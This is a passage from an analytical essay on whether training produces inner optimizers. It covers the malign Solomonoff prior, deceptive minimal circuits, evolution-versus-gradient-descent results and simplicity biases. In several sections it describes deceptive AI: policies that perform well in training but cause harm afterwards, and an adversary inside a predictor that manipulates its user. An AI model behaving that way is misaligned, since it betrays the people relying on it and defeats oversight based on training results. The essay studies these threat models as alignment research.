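The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a different problem in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable (no program can calculate it exactly), so the inhabitants cannot simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation. But a practical method would probably favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe whose inhabitants simulate other universes is extremely slow. The inhabitants might then have influence only over a prior that nobody can use. A commenter replied that one can influence a process without reproducing it, just as an expert can guess what makes a government trust its advisers without building a copy of the government. For nostalgebraist, the argument depends on whether such a shortcut exists, and its proponents had not shown that it does.

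The form of the time penalty also matters. Levin's complexity would add a penalty of about 400 bits to a simulation that ran for 10¹²⁰ steps. That is only 50 bytes, but it is at least ten times what the inhabitants gain by choosing their targets. An honest program that simulated our universe might incur a similar penalty, but a quick approximate predictor would not. A strict time limit would exclude both simulations.

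A commenter on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) proposed using such limits on length and running time, and noted that a standard guarantee still holds. If a predictor within the limits is 600 bits long, the procedure's total prediction error over the whole sequence exceeds that predictor's by at most 600 bits. Another commenter objected that this limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Giving the true outcome a one-in-a-million chance adds only about 20 bits to the total error, so a program with aims of its own could make a disastrous mistake on the most important decision and stay within the bound.

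Wyeth had been sceptical of Christiano's argument but came to think it had no obvious logical flaw. The Solomonoff prior does not assume that the predictor is part of the world it predicts. An honest program therefore needs bits to specify that its data come from a place with intelligent life, while the inhabitants of the other universe would look for such places anyway. But Wyeth also listed many conditions the argument requires, including that the other universe is simple, produces life fairly early and has vast computing resources, and that its inhabitants care about influencing other universes. Wyeth guessed that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

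The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's post, thought the danger arises for any powerful predictor that gives more weight to simple explanations and whose hypotheses are framed in terms of its own observations, not just for Solomonoff's prior. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also thinks the argument doesn't depend on Solomonoff's prior.

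Christiano's argument gives good reason to doubt that a preference for short programs excludes programs with aims inside them. Whether those programs outweigh the honest ones is much less certain. The answer may depend on a difference of a few hundred bits between programs of a million bytes, which nobody can calculate.

### The smallest circuit

Christiano attributed the problem with the universal prior to "too much compute" and suspected that it would disappear if one selected only for efficiency. In *Open question* (2018), he asked about boolean circuits. A boolean circuit is a fixed, loop-free arrangement of gates, each performing a simple operation such as AND or NOT on one or two bits. A program can repeat an instruction a million times with almost no increase in length, but a circuit needs separate gates for every repetition. Minimizing the number of gates therefore limits computation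 as well as description length. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates, so the shallowest circuit is the fastest if all the gates can work in parallel.

The smallest circuit that solves the single maze memorizes the solution, unlike the shortest program, which searches for it. The circuit needs essentially no gates, because its output can be 1,000 fixed turns, and a search would only add gates.

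Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon, roughly a reasoner that solves the problem only because doing so serves some other goal. Intuitively it couldn't, because if part of the circuit computes whether to solve the problem and outputs "yes", one could delete that part and wire in the answer. The new circuit would be smaller and could never decide to stop solving the problem. But Christiano saw two obstacles to proving this. Nobody had a precise definition of a daemon, and the parts of a circuit might be so tangled, or even encrypted, that no efficient method could find what to delete.

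The 2019 paper offers a broader conjecture, which it calls speculative, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. If so, such circuits never search for anything, even what their designers want. The claim about the smallest circuit looks doubtful when a task has many possible inputs. A complete table of answers for 100-bit inputs needs about 10³⁰ entries. If a search can find each answer within a million steps, a circuit of very roughly 10¹² gates can carry it out. That circuit is far smaller than the table, though a cleverer circuit that doesn't search might be smaller than both.

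Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) gives a counterexample to the hope that small circuits are safe. Hubinger considers many tasks of the form "classify this image according to this training data", and assumes that the smallest circuit that does well on all of them runs a learning procedure, which finds a good policy for the task at hand and then uses it. He also assumes that on at least one task the policy it finds is deceptive, meaning that it does well on the training data but causes harm elsewhere. He then combines the tasks into one large task, which presents them at random and requires the same average performance. The smallest circuit for the large task is the original circuit, and on some inputs it finds and runs the deceptive policy. Choosing the smallest circuit favors a small learning procedure, but that procedure need not favor small policies.

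Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, questioned the first assumption. He argued that people use machine learning because they can't write the right policy down, but the smallest circuit is by definition the best one that exists, whether or not anyone could have found it. He asked why such a circuit would learn a policy instead of having it built in. Hubinger replied that built-in answers need more gates as the number of tasks grows, while one learning procedure can serve them all. He gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where he would be surprised if anything were much faster than a method like gradient descent. Shah agreed that a lookup table would not work for infinitely many inputs, but still expected direct heuristics to beat learning.

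Another commenter noticed that the formal proof uses neither the meaning of "deceptive" nor the assumption that the circuit searches. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has any given property on one of them, then the smallest circuit for some single task has it too. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, and said the story about learning was there to make the assumptions plausible. The case against small circuits therefore depends much more on that story than on the proof.

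Kosoy's counterexample does not need a learning procedure. Suppose one trains a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. Predicting the opponent may require reproducing its reasoning, so even the smallest circuit may contain an adversary. Although the task arguably asked for an adversary, the circuit can still harm its user if the opponent knows that later games will differ from the training games. The opponent can play the training games so that the user wins by adopting a habit the opponent can exploit later. The circuit's predictions then help the user win throughout training and lose afterwards.

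The adversary in this case comes from the data, while the deceptive policy in Hubinger's example comes from a learning procedure that the circuit runs. Neither example shows that preferring small circuits creates an unwanted aim that would otherwise be absent. Together they make a guarantee covering every task hard to believe, since one bad task would break it. Predicting what happens on an ordinary task requires knowing how often the assumptions hold. Vendrov drew this distinction in a comment under *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. Hubinger had asked whether a time penalty could completely rule out deception, while Vendrov's own post was about the default case. Vendrov doubted that search was the most efficient method for the tasks and networks in use.

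### Short programs without a clear objective

If we grant premise 1 and running time matters little, the compression argument gives good reason to expect a program that searches, but weaker reason to expect one with a definite objective of its own.

One way through many mazes is to keep a hand on the right-hand wall, which always leads to the finish eventually if the maze has no loops. A program for this needs a rule for turning and a test for the exit, and could well be shorter than the 600-bit path-finder. It never compares routes, so it would not be a mesa-optimizer under the 2019 definition, but it compresses the list of turns at least as well as the path-finder does. Supporting premise 4 requires showing that an optimizer is shorter than every other method, not just shorter than a memorized list.

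Even a program that contains optimizers may have no objective as a whole. The simulated universe in Christiano's argument consists of physics and an output rule, and its inhabitants may want many different things. A commenter on Vendrov's post made the related point that most short programs that produce a given behaviour are not coherent optimizers. A program might search in one part of a task and follow fixed rules in another, with no single goal that explains both.

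Hubinger (2019) argues that if a short program does have an objective, that objective will probably be wrong, because most possible objectives, especially the very simple ones, are not what the designers intended. But under the Solomonoff prior, the total weight of the wrong objectives depends on their lengths as well as their number. In the red-door example, suppose two programs differ only in whether they aim for doors or for red things. If "red" takes ten fewer bits to specify than "door", the wrong program gets 1,024 times the weight of the right one. If "red" takes ten more bits, it would take 1,024 wrong programs of that length to match the weight of the right one. So even in this idealized setting, premise 5 depends on which objectives are short in the chosen language, and a single blue door in the training data could rule out the program that aims for red things.

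## Is gradient descent a form of selection?

According to premise 1, training picks among many algorithms, and their scores and the biases of the training process determine which one it picks. This is true by definition of a procedure that examines every short program. Gradient descent examines almost none of the possible algorithms, yet many people call it a selection process and compare it to evolution. Several researchers have also proved that gradient descent and evolution nearly coincide under certain conditions, which might seem to show that premise 1 holds for gradient descent after all.

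### Three contrasts

People who disagree about whether gradient descent is selection often have different distinctions in mind. One is whether a process scores many candidates or works on just one. Another is whether it can jump to any candidate or only to close neighbours of the current one. A third is whether its result depends only on how well the candidates score, or also on its starting point and path.

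These contrasts are independent of each other. One could train the one-parameter network from the first section by solving 2w = 6 and setting w to 3. This method compares no candidates, covers any distance in one step and gives the same result from any start. Gradient descent on that network takes only small steps, but it also ends at 3 from any start. A dog breeder compares many puppies in every generation, but the dogs available after ten generations depend heavily on the first pair.

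| Process | Candidates scored per step | Size of a move | Does the start affect the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the best of a million random networks | A million, in a single step | Unlimited | There is no start |
| Solving 2w = 6 | None | Unlimited | No |
| Gradient descent, one low point in the loss | One | Small | No |
| Gradient descent, several separate low points | One | Small | Yes |
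| Breeding dogs | Many | Small | Yes |

Premise 1 is about the last column. Comparing many candidates and making long jumps are relevant to the premise only as reasons to think that the result doesn't depend on the starting point or the route.

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski counts gradient descent as selection although it is local. Demski argues that every option stays available throughout, and that a local method merely considers a shorter list of them. Demski also argues that only the end result matters, so gradient descent can run for millions of steps before it does anything useful. Choosing which option to try next is itself a control problem, Demski adds, because each evaluation uses computing time that can't be recovered. On this account, gradient descent is a selection process guided by a controller. But the options are available only in a weak sense. Although a programmer could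 set w to −40, gradient descent at w = 1 has no way to try that value.

In an online exchange about mesa-optimization, Rohin Shah said that following a gradient in supervised learning, where every training example comes with the right answer, did not look like search to him. Reinforcement learning with a sparse reward did, because the system gets feedback so rarely that it has to try things out. He thought training with demonstrations or frequent rewards was more like following someone's instructions. Shah's test is how much guidance each step gets, which differs from both Demski's criterion and the one premise 1 needs.

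The readers who disagreed in the comments on Raymond Douglas's *Optimisation* also partly differed over what counts as a candidate. One saw no pool of candidates in gradient descent. The other stressed that gradient descent and natural selection both work locally and with very little foresight, and counted the possible next steps as the candidates. The second view can be made exact, because among all steps of the same very short length, the step directly against the gradient lowers the loss the most. Gradient descent therefore moves to the network that a comparison of all the current network's close neighbours would pick, but it makes no such comparison, and the neighbours are all almost the same network.

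### Natural selection on a single number

The link with natural selection is easiest to see for an organism with one trait, x. Let f(x) be its fitness, here simply a score that is higher for better-adapted organisms. In each generation the parent has two offspring, at x + d and x − d, and one of them survives to become the next parent. A logistic rule gives the chance that it is the one at x + d:

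P = 1 / (1 + e^(−b[f(x + d) − f(x − d)]))

The number b is the strength of selection. If b is zero, both offspring are equally likely to survive, and if b is very large, the fitter one almost always does.

The trait moves by +d with probability P and by −d with probability 1 − P, so the expected step is d(2P − 1). For small d, the difference in fitness is about 2d f′(x), where f′(x) is the slope of the fitness. Substituting this into P gives

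expected step ≈ d tanh(b d f′(x))

The function tanh(z) is close to z when z is small and levels off at 1 when z is large. So if b d f′(x) is small, the expected step is about b d² f′(x). This is a gradient step with learning rate b d², produced by selection without calculating the slope.

The one-parameter network can serve as the organism, with fitness equal to minus the loss. At w = 1 the slope of the fitness is 16. With b = 1 and d = 0.01, the offspring at 1.01 survives with probability 0.58, and the expected step is 0.00159, very close to the gradient formula's 0.0016. With d = 0.1, the fitter offspring survives with probability 0.96, and the expected step is 0.092, well short of the formula's 0.16, so the correspondence holds only for small mutations.

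It also holds only on average. With d = 0.01, every step has length 0.01, about six times the expected step, and many steps go the wrong way. Over 100 generations, the steady part adds up to about 0.15 and the random part to about 0.1. If the slope continues, the steady part dominates over longer periods.

The rule uses only the fitness at x + d and x − d, so a much higher peak at x = 50 would make no difference to an organism at x = 1. Larger mutations might find that peak, but then the expected step would no longer follow the local slope.

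### A general result and its critics

Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, extended this argument to any number of traits. He assumes a fitness function that never changes and a genome that is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers. Mutations are vanishingly small and equally likely in every direction. The population is a single parent that splits into two offspring, one of which survives, and no genes mix. Any survival rule works as long as a bigger fitness advantage never lowers an offspring's chances. Under these assumptions, the average step points along the gradient of fitness, because mutations at right angles to the gradient don't change fitness, so they are as likely to survive as their opposites and cancel out on average.

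Sourbut stressed that none of these assumptions fully holds in nature. He also sketched two versions for larger populations. In one, each mutation spreads to the whole population or dies out before the next appears. In the other, many mutations circulate at once, but genes eventually mix throughout, so the population never splits into species.

The writer nostalgebraist objected to calling this an equivalence. "Stochastic gradient descent" usually means that the noise comes from estimating the gradient on a random batch of data. If two parameters have an average slope of zero, but every training example pushes both up or both down, stochastic gradient descent will always move them together, while Sourbut's mutations move them independently. The length of the average step in Sourbut's setup also depends on the survival rule, whereas plain gradient descent has a fixed learning rate.

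Sourbut liked the two-parameter example, and replied that a more detailed model with randomly varying environments could produce the same correlation. He granted that he had not shown the noise to be equivalent, but thought this and the step length were minor details, since practical training methods also adjust their step lengths in various ways. But nostalgebraist argued that people keep inventing new training methods because the differences matter, and that one can't call a difference minor without saying which conclusion the comparison is meant to support. Sourbut later described his models as belonging to the broad family of stochastic gradient methods, a weaker and more defensible claim.

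Another of nostalgebraist's points matters more for premise 1. Any method that can only test the score within a tiny distance of the current point, and treats all directions alike, will move along the gradient on average, because at that scale only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another. The assumption of tiny, symmetric mutations therefore almost guarantees the result. The result shows little more than that both processes are local and favour improvement.

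He also expected a population spread over a neural network's loss landscape to split quickly into separate groups, each following its own path downhill. For example, in the two-parameter network with output a × b × x, gradient descent never moves if a and b both start at zero. Random mutations would carry some runs towards two positive numbers and as many towards two negative ones, and both kinds would learn the task. The averages of a and b over all the runs would stay at zero, as in gradient descent, but a network with those average values outputs zero for every input. No individual run would resemble gradient descent, even though the averages match it.

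### More formal versions

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for a single neural network. The procedure adds a small random number with standard deviation σ to every parameter. If the loss U falls, it keeps the change. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise restores the old network. In the limit of small changes, the parameters follow gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2, plus random noise. If the procedure never accepts a rise in the loss, the average step has the same direction, but its length no longer depends on how steep the loss is.

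Whitelam and colleagues tested this on two networks, with 90 and 7,489 parameters, that learned a sine curve. When they averaged the parameters over many independent runs from the same start, the result was almost the same network that gradient descent produced. Individual runs scattered around that network, and at one noisier setting, with β = 1,000, they bore little resemblance to it. The match also got worse as the mutations got larger. With somewhat larger mutations, the process still learned but no longer followed gradient descent, and very large ones would prevent it from learning in any reasonable time.

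Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023), started from a population genetics model that assumes strong selection and mutations so rare that each can spread through the population without competing with others. The corresponding algorithm tries random changes to a network and keeps the best. They proved that if the changes are small, the loss surface is smooth and the gradient isn't zero, the best of N random changes approaches the gradient step as N goes to infinity.

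N can be enormous. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random direction lies within a given angle of the gradient. For an angle of 60 degrees, the chance is about one in 20 million with 100 parameters and about 10⁻⁶⁴ with 1,000. An evolutionary method can still make progress with far fewer tries, because any direction with a slight downhill component helps, but its individual steps will point in very different directions from the gradient.

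Steven Frank's approach is more abstract. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, begins with an identity from evolutionary biology that splits any change in a population's average trait into two parts. One part comes from some types becoming more common, the other from the types themselves changing. Frank rewrites this as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

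where θ is the list of parameters or traits. The force f is usually the slope of performance, the matrix M rescales movement in different directions, b is a bias such as momentum carried over from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. In natural selection, M measures how much the population varies in each direction, since selection can't change a trait that everyone shares. In plain gradient descent, M treats every direction alike.

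The one-trait organism fits this pattern. Two offspring at x + d and x − d have a variance of d², and the slope of their relative success is b f′(x), with b again the strength of selection. Multiplying the two gives b d² f′(x), as before. Frank calls the law at this stage "simply a notational partition of change." That makes it general enough to fit almost every learning algorithm, so we can't use it to predict which networks a particular one will produce.

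In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) makes the same complaint and calls Whitelam and colleagues' result "scientifically inert" for biologists because its acceptance rule comes from physics. He derives gradient methods from a model of organisms that reproduce asexually and have continuous traits. A large population evolves almost predictably, but one can divide it into small lineages that drift at random. For the lineages to add up to the whole, their drift must have a particular size that depends on the mutation rate and on how the variation within each lineage changes. With the right noise added, stochastic gradient descent and several more elaborate methods faithfully simulate this kind of evolution. Adam, a widely used training method, needs a change to how it handles momentum.

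### Equivalence makes evolution local too

These results justify applying some ideas from each subject to the other. Sourbut thinks the main conclusion people want from the comparison is that selecting for things that achieve X need not produce things that want X. That conclusion is close to premise 5 and requires only that both processes respond to results. The comparison with human minds is looser, because evolution acts on genomes, and a person's brain also develops and learns during life. Sourbut likens genomes more to training settings, reward models or a curriculum than to a finished network.

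The results don't support premise 1. They connect gradient descent to evolution by restricting evolution to small changes around a current organism or population. Where such a process ends may depend on where it starts. Grimmer describes a long dispute in biology about this. Sewall Wright argued in the 1930s that a population that reached a local fitness peak would stay there, even if higher peaks existed, unless chance carried a small group across the valley between them. Ronald Fisher thought chance played a much smaller part. Neither assumed that selection compares all possible organisms and keeps the best.

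Evolution with large, unrestricted mutations would come closer to the search that premise 1 describes, but the proofs that gradient descent is like evolution don't apply to it. So even if that kind of evolution searches widely, the proofs don't show that gradient descent does too.

There is one partial exception. Whitelam and colleagues point out that if their procedure sometimes accepts a worse network and runs for long enough, the probability of finding the network at any parameter setting becomes proportional to e^(−βU), where U is the loss. This probability doesn't depend on the starting point, which is what premise 1 needs. But reaching it may take a very long time, because the procedure has to pass through higher losses to get from one low-loss region to another. The waiting time grows roughly as e^(βh), where h is the increase in loss along the way. With β = 1,000 and h = 0.1, that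 is a factor of about 3 × 10⁴³. If the procedure never accepts a worse network, it isn't guaranteed to find the lowest loss.

The route training takes might hardly matter if noise in ordinary training helps a network over low barriers, or if a network with billions of parameters has few barriers to cross. Evidence for either would have to come from studying neural networks, since the comparison with evolution doesn't provide it.

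### Evolution strategies against gradients

The sceptical reader under *Optimisation* cited an experiment as a sign that the difference between the two kinds of process matters in practice. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary method to fine-tune every parameter of language models with up to eight billion parameters. They compared it with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that use gradients.

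Their method belongs to a family called evolution strategies. In each round it makes 30 copies of the model, adds different random noise to each copy's parameters, and measures how well each does on the task. It then moves the original model by a weighted sum of the noise:

θ ← θ + α (1/N) Σ Zₙεₙ

Here εₙ is the noise added to copy n, N is the number of copies and α is the learning rate. Zₙ is copy n's score relative to the others, so the model moves towards the noise in better copies and away from the noise in worse ones. The method then discards all 30 copies and keeps only the updated model, so it compares many candidates at each step but follows a single path.

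GRPO also compares candidates, which are several answers the model writes to the same question. The gradient makes the better answers more likely. When the reward depends only on the final answer, this is the sparse-reward kind of training that Shah counted as search, although it never compares two networks.

The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Qiu and colleagues found that evolution strategies did better than reinforcement learning on all seven models they tested. On average, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better version of GRPO. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, went from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent with evolution strategies but never got above 0.5 per cent with PPO or GRPO. Qiu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning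 had too few good answers to learn from, whereas changing the parameters directly could produce a better model to build on.

Qiu and colleagues also trained models to give short answers, rewarding only brevity. Models trained with GRPO sometimes answered with a few nonsensical symbols unless there was a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies never did this, even without the penalty. Qiu and colleagues explain that evolution strategies optimize the average score of many nearby models, and a trick that works only at one precise setting of the parameters scores poorly on average. If that is right, the two methods have different inductive biases, and a forecast of what one will produce doesn't carry over to the other.

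The advantage in accuracy mostly disappeared in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which compared GRPO with the same evolutionary method on two small models and four tasks. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. On Countdown, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 56.4 per cent with GRPO and 53.0 with evolution strategies, whereas Qiu and colleagues had reported 14.8 and 37.3 for the same model. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, the evolutionary scores are similar, at 15.2 in the newer paper and 16.8 in the earlier one, but the GRPO scores are 37.6 and 14.5. The earlier GRPO run therefore looks weak, for the Llama model in particular. Abdi and colleagues suspect that the two teams implemented, tuned or evaluated the methods differently.

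They found a clearer difference in how well the models kept their earlier abilities. After about 200 rounds, the model trained with evolution strategies had nearly stopped improving at Countdown, but its score on a test of earlier abilities kept falling, eventually by about 10 per cent. With GRPO, that score stayed stable.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) looked more closely at the resulting networks in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension, first separately and then one after another. Evolution strategies, run for 300 rounds, did slightly better than GRPO on each task trained separately. For the sequence, evolution strategies ran for 100 rounds per task, because longer runs made the model forget earlier tasks.

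| Measure | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy after training on it alone (100 rounds) | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Distance moved in parameter space, after Countdown | 87.3 | 1.0 |
| Parameters that barely changed, after Countdown | 3.8% | 88.0% |
| General knowledge after all four tasks (77.5% before) | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Following instructions after all four tasks (79.7% before) | 81.9% | 78.4% |

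The two methods had moved the model in almost perpendicular directions, and one had moved it 87 times as far. Hoy and colleagues explain this with a random walk. Most directions in parameter space barely affect the task, so the copies' scores give almost no information about them and the noise accumulates. If every direction were like that, the model would move a distance of about √(α²Td/N) after T rounds with d parameters. With their settings (α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and about four billion parameters), this comes to 87, which is what they measured. Under a simple linear model of the reward, less than one part in a hundred million of the squared movement in each round goes along the gradient, and the learning comes from that part.

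When Hoy and colleagues blended the two finished networks in different proportions, the blends performed about as well as the originals or better. So no region of poor performance lies between the two, and the evolutionary method hadn't jumped to a distant region that gradients couldn't reach. Both methods stayed near the pretrained model, which gradient descent had produced. The experiments compare two ways of adjusting a trained network, so training from scratch could turn out differently.

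The results are mixed for premise 1. Two networks that started out the same and scored nearly the same on the task had forgotten different things, so the score alone did not determine the outcome. Someone who accepts premise 1 can attribute the difference to the biases of each method. But Hoy and colleagues attribute much of it to random drift, which isn't a preference for any kind of algorithm. None of these experiments tested whether either network searched internally.

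Researchers disagree about whether evolution strategies are selection or indirect gradient descent. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives the usual view, that the method uses random changes to approximate a gradient. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) argues that this is wrong for large language models. It reports rounds in which every altered copy scored worse than the original, but the original went on to improve. It concludes that the method works by finding good candidates and moving towards them, as other evolutionary methods do.

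The observation seems to fit either view. Noise in billions of parameters may harm every copy, but the update uses only the differences between copies, so the shared harm doesn't affect the weights. Averaging also shrinks the noise. With 30 copies and the learning rate that Qiu and colleagues used, the model moves only about one-eleventh as far as each copy did. If harm grows with the square of the distance, the model suffers less than a hundredth of the harm that each copy did. The remaining differences between copies could still indicate which direction improves performance.

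### Selection inside one network

The candidates might also be parts of a single network. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large, randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork that could learn the task about as well if trained alone from the same starting values. A network with 1,000 connections has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subnetworks, or about 10³⁰¹, if one counts every way of keeping some connections and dropping the rest. A commenter under *Optimisation* suggested that gradient descent works by putting selection pressure on circuits that already exist in the random starting network, and then fine-tuning them. Another replied that, as far as they knew, this was false, but neither gave evidence.

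Competition of this kind could arise without any step that compares circuits. Suppose a network contains two circuits that do the same job. Each multiplies the input x by three equal weights in a row, so circuits with weights p and q contribute p³x and q³x to the output, which should total 3x. If p starts at 0.2 and q at 0.1, the first circuit initially contributes eight times as much as the second. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the product of the other two weights in its circuit, so p grows at a rate proportional to p² and q at a rate proportional to q². By the time the output is correct, p is about 1.44 and q about 0.18. Training has in effect selected the first circuit, which now contributes roughly 550 times as much as the second.

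The competition depends on each circuit being a chain of weights. If each circuit had a single weight, both would grow by the same amount, to 1.55 and 1.45, and neither would come to dominate. Real circuits also share connections, so training can't strengthen one without altering others.

There is some evidence that training can concentrate its changes in part of a network. Abdi and colleagues found that GRPO left about 95 per cent of parameters almost untouched, which agrees with earlier work on reinforcement learning. But those models were already pretrained, and the unchanged parameters still take part in every computation, so the finding doesn't show that training picked out a ready-made circuit from a random network.

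Even if this counts as selection, it fits premise 1 awkwardly. In the example, either circuit could have done the whole job perfectly, and the one that started out stronger won. Swapping the two starting values would have reversed the result without changing the final score or the length of either circuit. A circuit that helped more with the task would also grow faster, so usefulness would matter as well as starting strength. But it would have to be useful early in training, before another circuit had won, and a circuit that becomes useful only when complete might never compete.

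## Does training favour algorithms with short descriptions?

If premise 3 is right, training should be more likely to produce a short algorithm than a long one that would score equally well. The usual evidence is that large networks often perform well on new data, even though they have enough parameters to memorize their training data. Many researchers attribute this to a simplicity bias, but they measure simplicity in several ways, most of which aren't description length.

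### Four kinds of simplicity

Description length is the number of bits needed to write an algorithm in a fixed language. Parameter norm measures how large a network's parameters are, usually by summing their squares. Parameter volume is the share of all parameter settings that produce a given behaviour. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.

These measures can disagree even in the two-parameter network with output a × b × x. Many pairs of parameters multiply to 3. The pair (3, 1) takes two digits to write down, and its squares add up to 10. The pair with the smallest norm has both parameters equal to √3, a decimal that never ends, and its squares add up to 6. A penalty on the norm would therefore replace two whole numbers with two endless decimals, without changing the network's outputs.

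A function with a short description can also be more sensitive to changes in its input than one with a long description. A program that reports whether a list of 100 bits contains an odd number of ones is very short, but flipping any bit reverses its answer, so no function is more sensitive. A rule that multiplies each bit by its own arbitrary weight and checks whether the total passes a threshold needs a much longer description, but flipping one bit usually leaves its answer unchanged.

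Theorists have established some of these preferences for particular combinations of training method and loss. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) lists results showing that gradient methods select solutions with a small norm, solutions that separate classes by a wide margin, and flat solutions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. Many developers also use weight decay, which favours a small norm directly by shrinking every parameter slightly at each step.

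Flatness differs from volume because it depends on how a network implements its function. The pairs (30, 0.1) and (√3, √3) give the same outputs, but a small change to the second parameter moves the output 17 times as far for the first pair as for the second. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) cites a general result of this kind for ReLU networks, a common type whose units output zero instead of any negative number. Rescaling the parameters of these networks can make several standard measures of flatness arbitrarily large or small without changing the function.

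Description length has the least direct evidence of the four, because nobody can compute the shortest description of what a trained network does. Researchers use substitutes, such as how well a table of the network's outputs compresses.

### The information funnel

The "information funnel" that Hubinger and colleagues describe between a genome and the brain it specifies is very narrow. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so it holds about six billion bits. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections, and recording one bit per connection would take some 16,000 times the genome's capacity. The genome therefore can't list the connections. It instead specifies rules by which a brain grows and learns, so a brain design can't arise unless compact rules can produce it.

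Gradient descent sets a network's parameters directly, without first encoding them in a shorter description. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters takes 16 billion bits to store, whatever it computes, and each training step can adjust every parameter separately. Setting a thousand parameters to a regular pattern takes as much space as setting them to a thousand unrelated values, and the pattern lowers the loss only if it improves the network's outputs.

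The size of a network still limits what it can store. Suppose a language model has ten billion 16-bit parameters and its training text has ten trillion words. That leaves 0.016 bits per word, so the model can't memorize the text and has to rely on regularities. If it is already using all its parameters, a more compact method for one task would free some of them for other tasks, which could lower the loss. This pressure towards compactness is weak or absent in a network with spare capacity. It also favours using fewer parameters, which isn't the same as having a shorter program.

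### The volume argument

Some researchers think training favours compact algorithms even without a funnel, because compact algorithms take up more of parameter space. John Wentworth's argument for expecting compactness, described earlier, is of this kind.

Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters of 8 bits each. One behaviour appears whenever 20 particular parameters have particular values, whatever the values of the other 980. A random setting of the parameters produces this behaviour with probability 2⁻¹⁶⁰. Another behaviour requires particular values for 50 parameters, so its probability is 2⁻⁴⁰⁰. If both fit the training data, a network drawn at random from those that fit is 2²⁴⁰, or about 10⁷², times as likely to have the first behaviour, even if the loss does not reward compactness.

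A mechanism's volume depends on the number of ways to build it as well as on its size. As an extreme case, suppose any 20 of the 1,000 parameters could do the first job, and any 50 could do the second. There are about 2¹³⁸ ways to choose 20 parameters and about 2²⁸² ways to choose 50. The two volumes rise to roughly 2⁻²² and 2⁻¹¹⁸, and the advantage of the smaller mechanism falls from 240 bits to 96, which is still enormous.

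Volume resembles circuit size more than program length. An ordinary network passes its input once through a series of layers, so, like a circuit, it needs new parts each time it repeats a step. If one step fixes 100 parameters to 8 bits each, ten steps fix 8,000 bits, but a program could describe the step once in about 800 bits and add a short instruction to repeat it. The smallest circuit for a task may contain no search even when the shortest program does, as in the single-maze example.

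A theorem by Madhow and Wang shows the same dependence on network size. It concerns a procedure, impossible to run in practice, that picks uniformly at random from all the parameter settings of a large network that fit the data. Suppose a small network, w units wide and d layers deep, computes the true function. A larger network, W wide and D deep, can contain the small one in a huge number of ways, most of which leave many parameters nearly free. With high probability, the randomly chosen network is wrong on at most a fraction of about wdWD/n of new inputs, where n is the number of training examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. With w = 5, d = 3, W = 100 and D = 10, this is 15,000/n, although the large network has more than 90,000 parameters. The bound is lower when a smaller network can compute the true function, whether or not a short program can.

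### Networks with no short description

One objection to premise 3 is that many networks have no description shorter than their own parameters. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand n-bit files can be shortened by more than ten bits. Almost every parameter setting is therefore incompressible, including almost all of those that produce the 20-parameter behaviour.

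A commenter on *Deep learning as program synthesis* made the related point that all networks with the same architecture have the same description length (the number of parameters times the precision of each), so it is unclear how training could prefer a shorter one. Zach Furman, the post's author, replied by distinguishing the parameters from the "effective program" they implement, and both from the function that program computes. He compared a network to a reconfigurable chip. Every configuration file for the chip has the same length, but some produce much simpler circuits because they leave parts of the chip unused.

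Furman's reply works in the 1,000-parameter example because 7,840 of the file's 8,000 bits are irrelevant to the behaviour. It works less well if most of the parameters matter. A network that stores many unrelated facts may need nearly all its parameters, and its effective program could then be almost as long as the file, leaving no short algorithm for premise 3 to favour.

### Comparing gradient descent with random sampling

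The volume argument describes random sampling, so it predicts the result of training only if gradient descent produces each behaviour about as often as random sampling would. Several teams have tested whether it does.

Mingard and colleagues trained a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. It had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and about 1.9 million parameters. They used 10,000 training images and stopped each run as soon as the network classified all of them correctly. They then recorded its answers on 100 test images and treated each pattern of answers as a different function. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible patterns. They repeated this a million times from random starting points and counted how often each pattern appeared.

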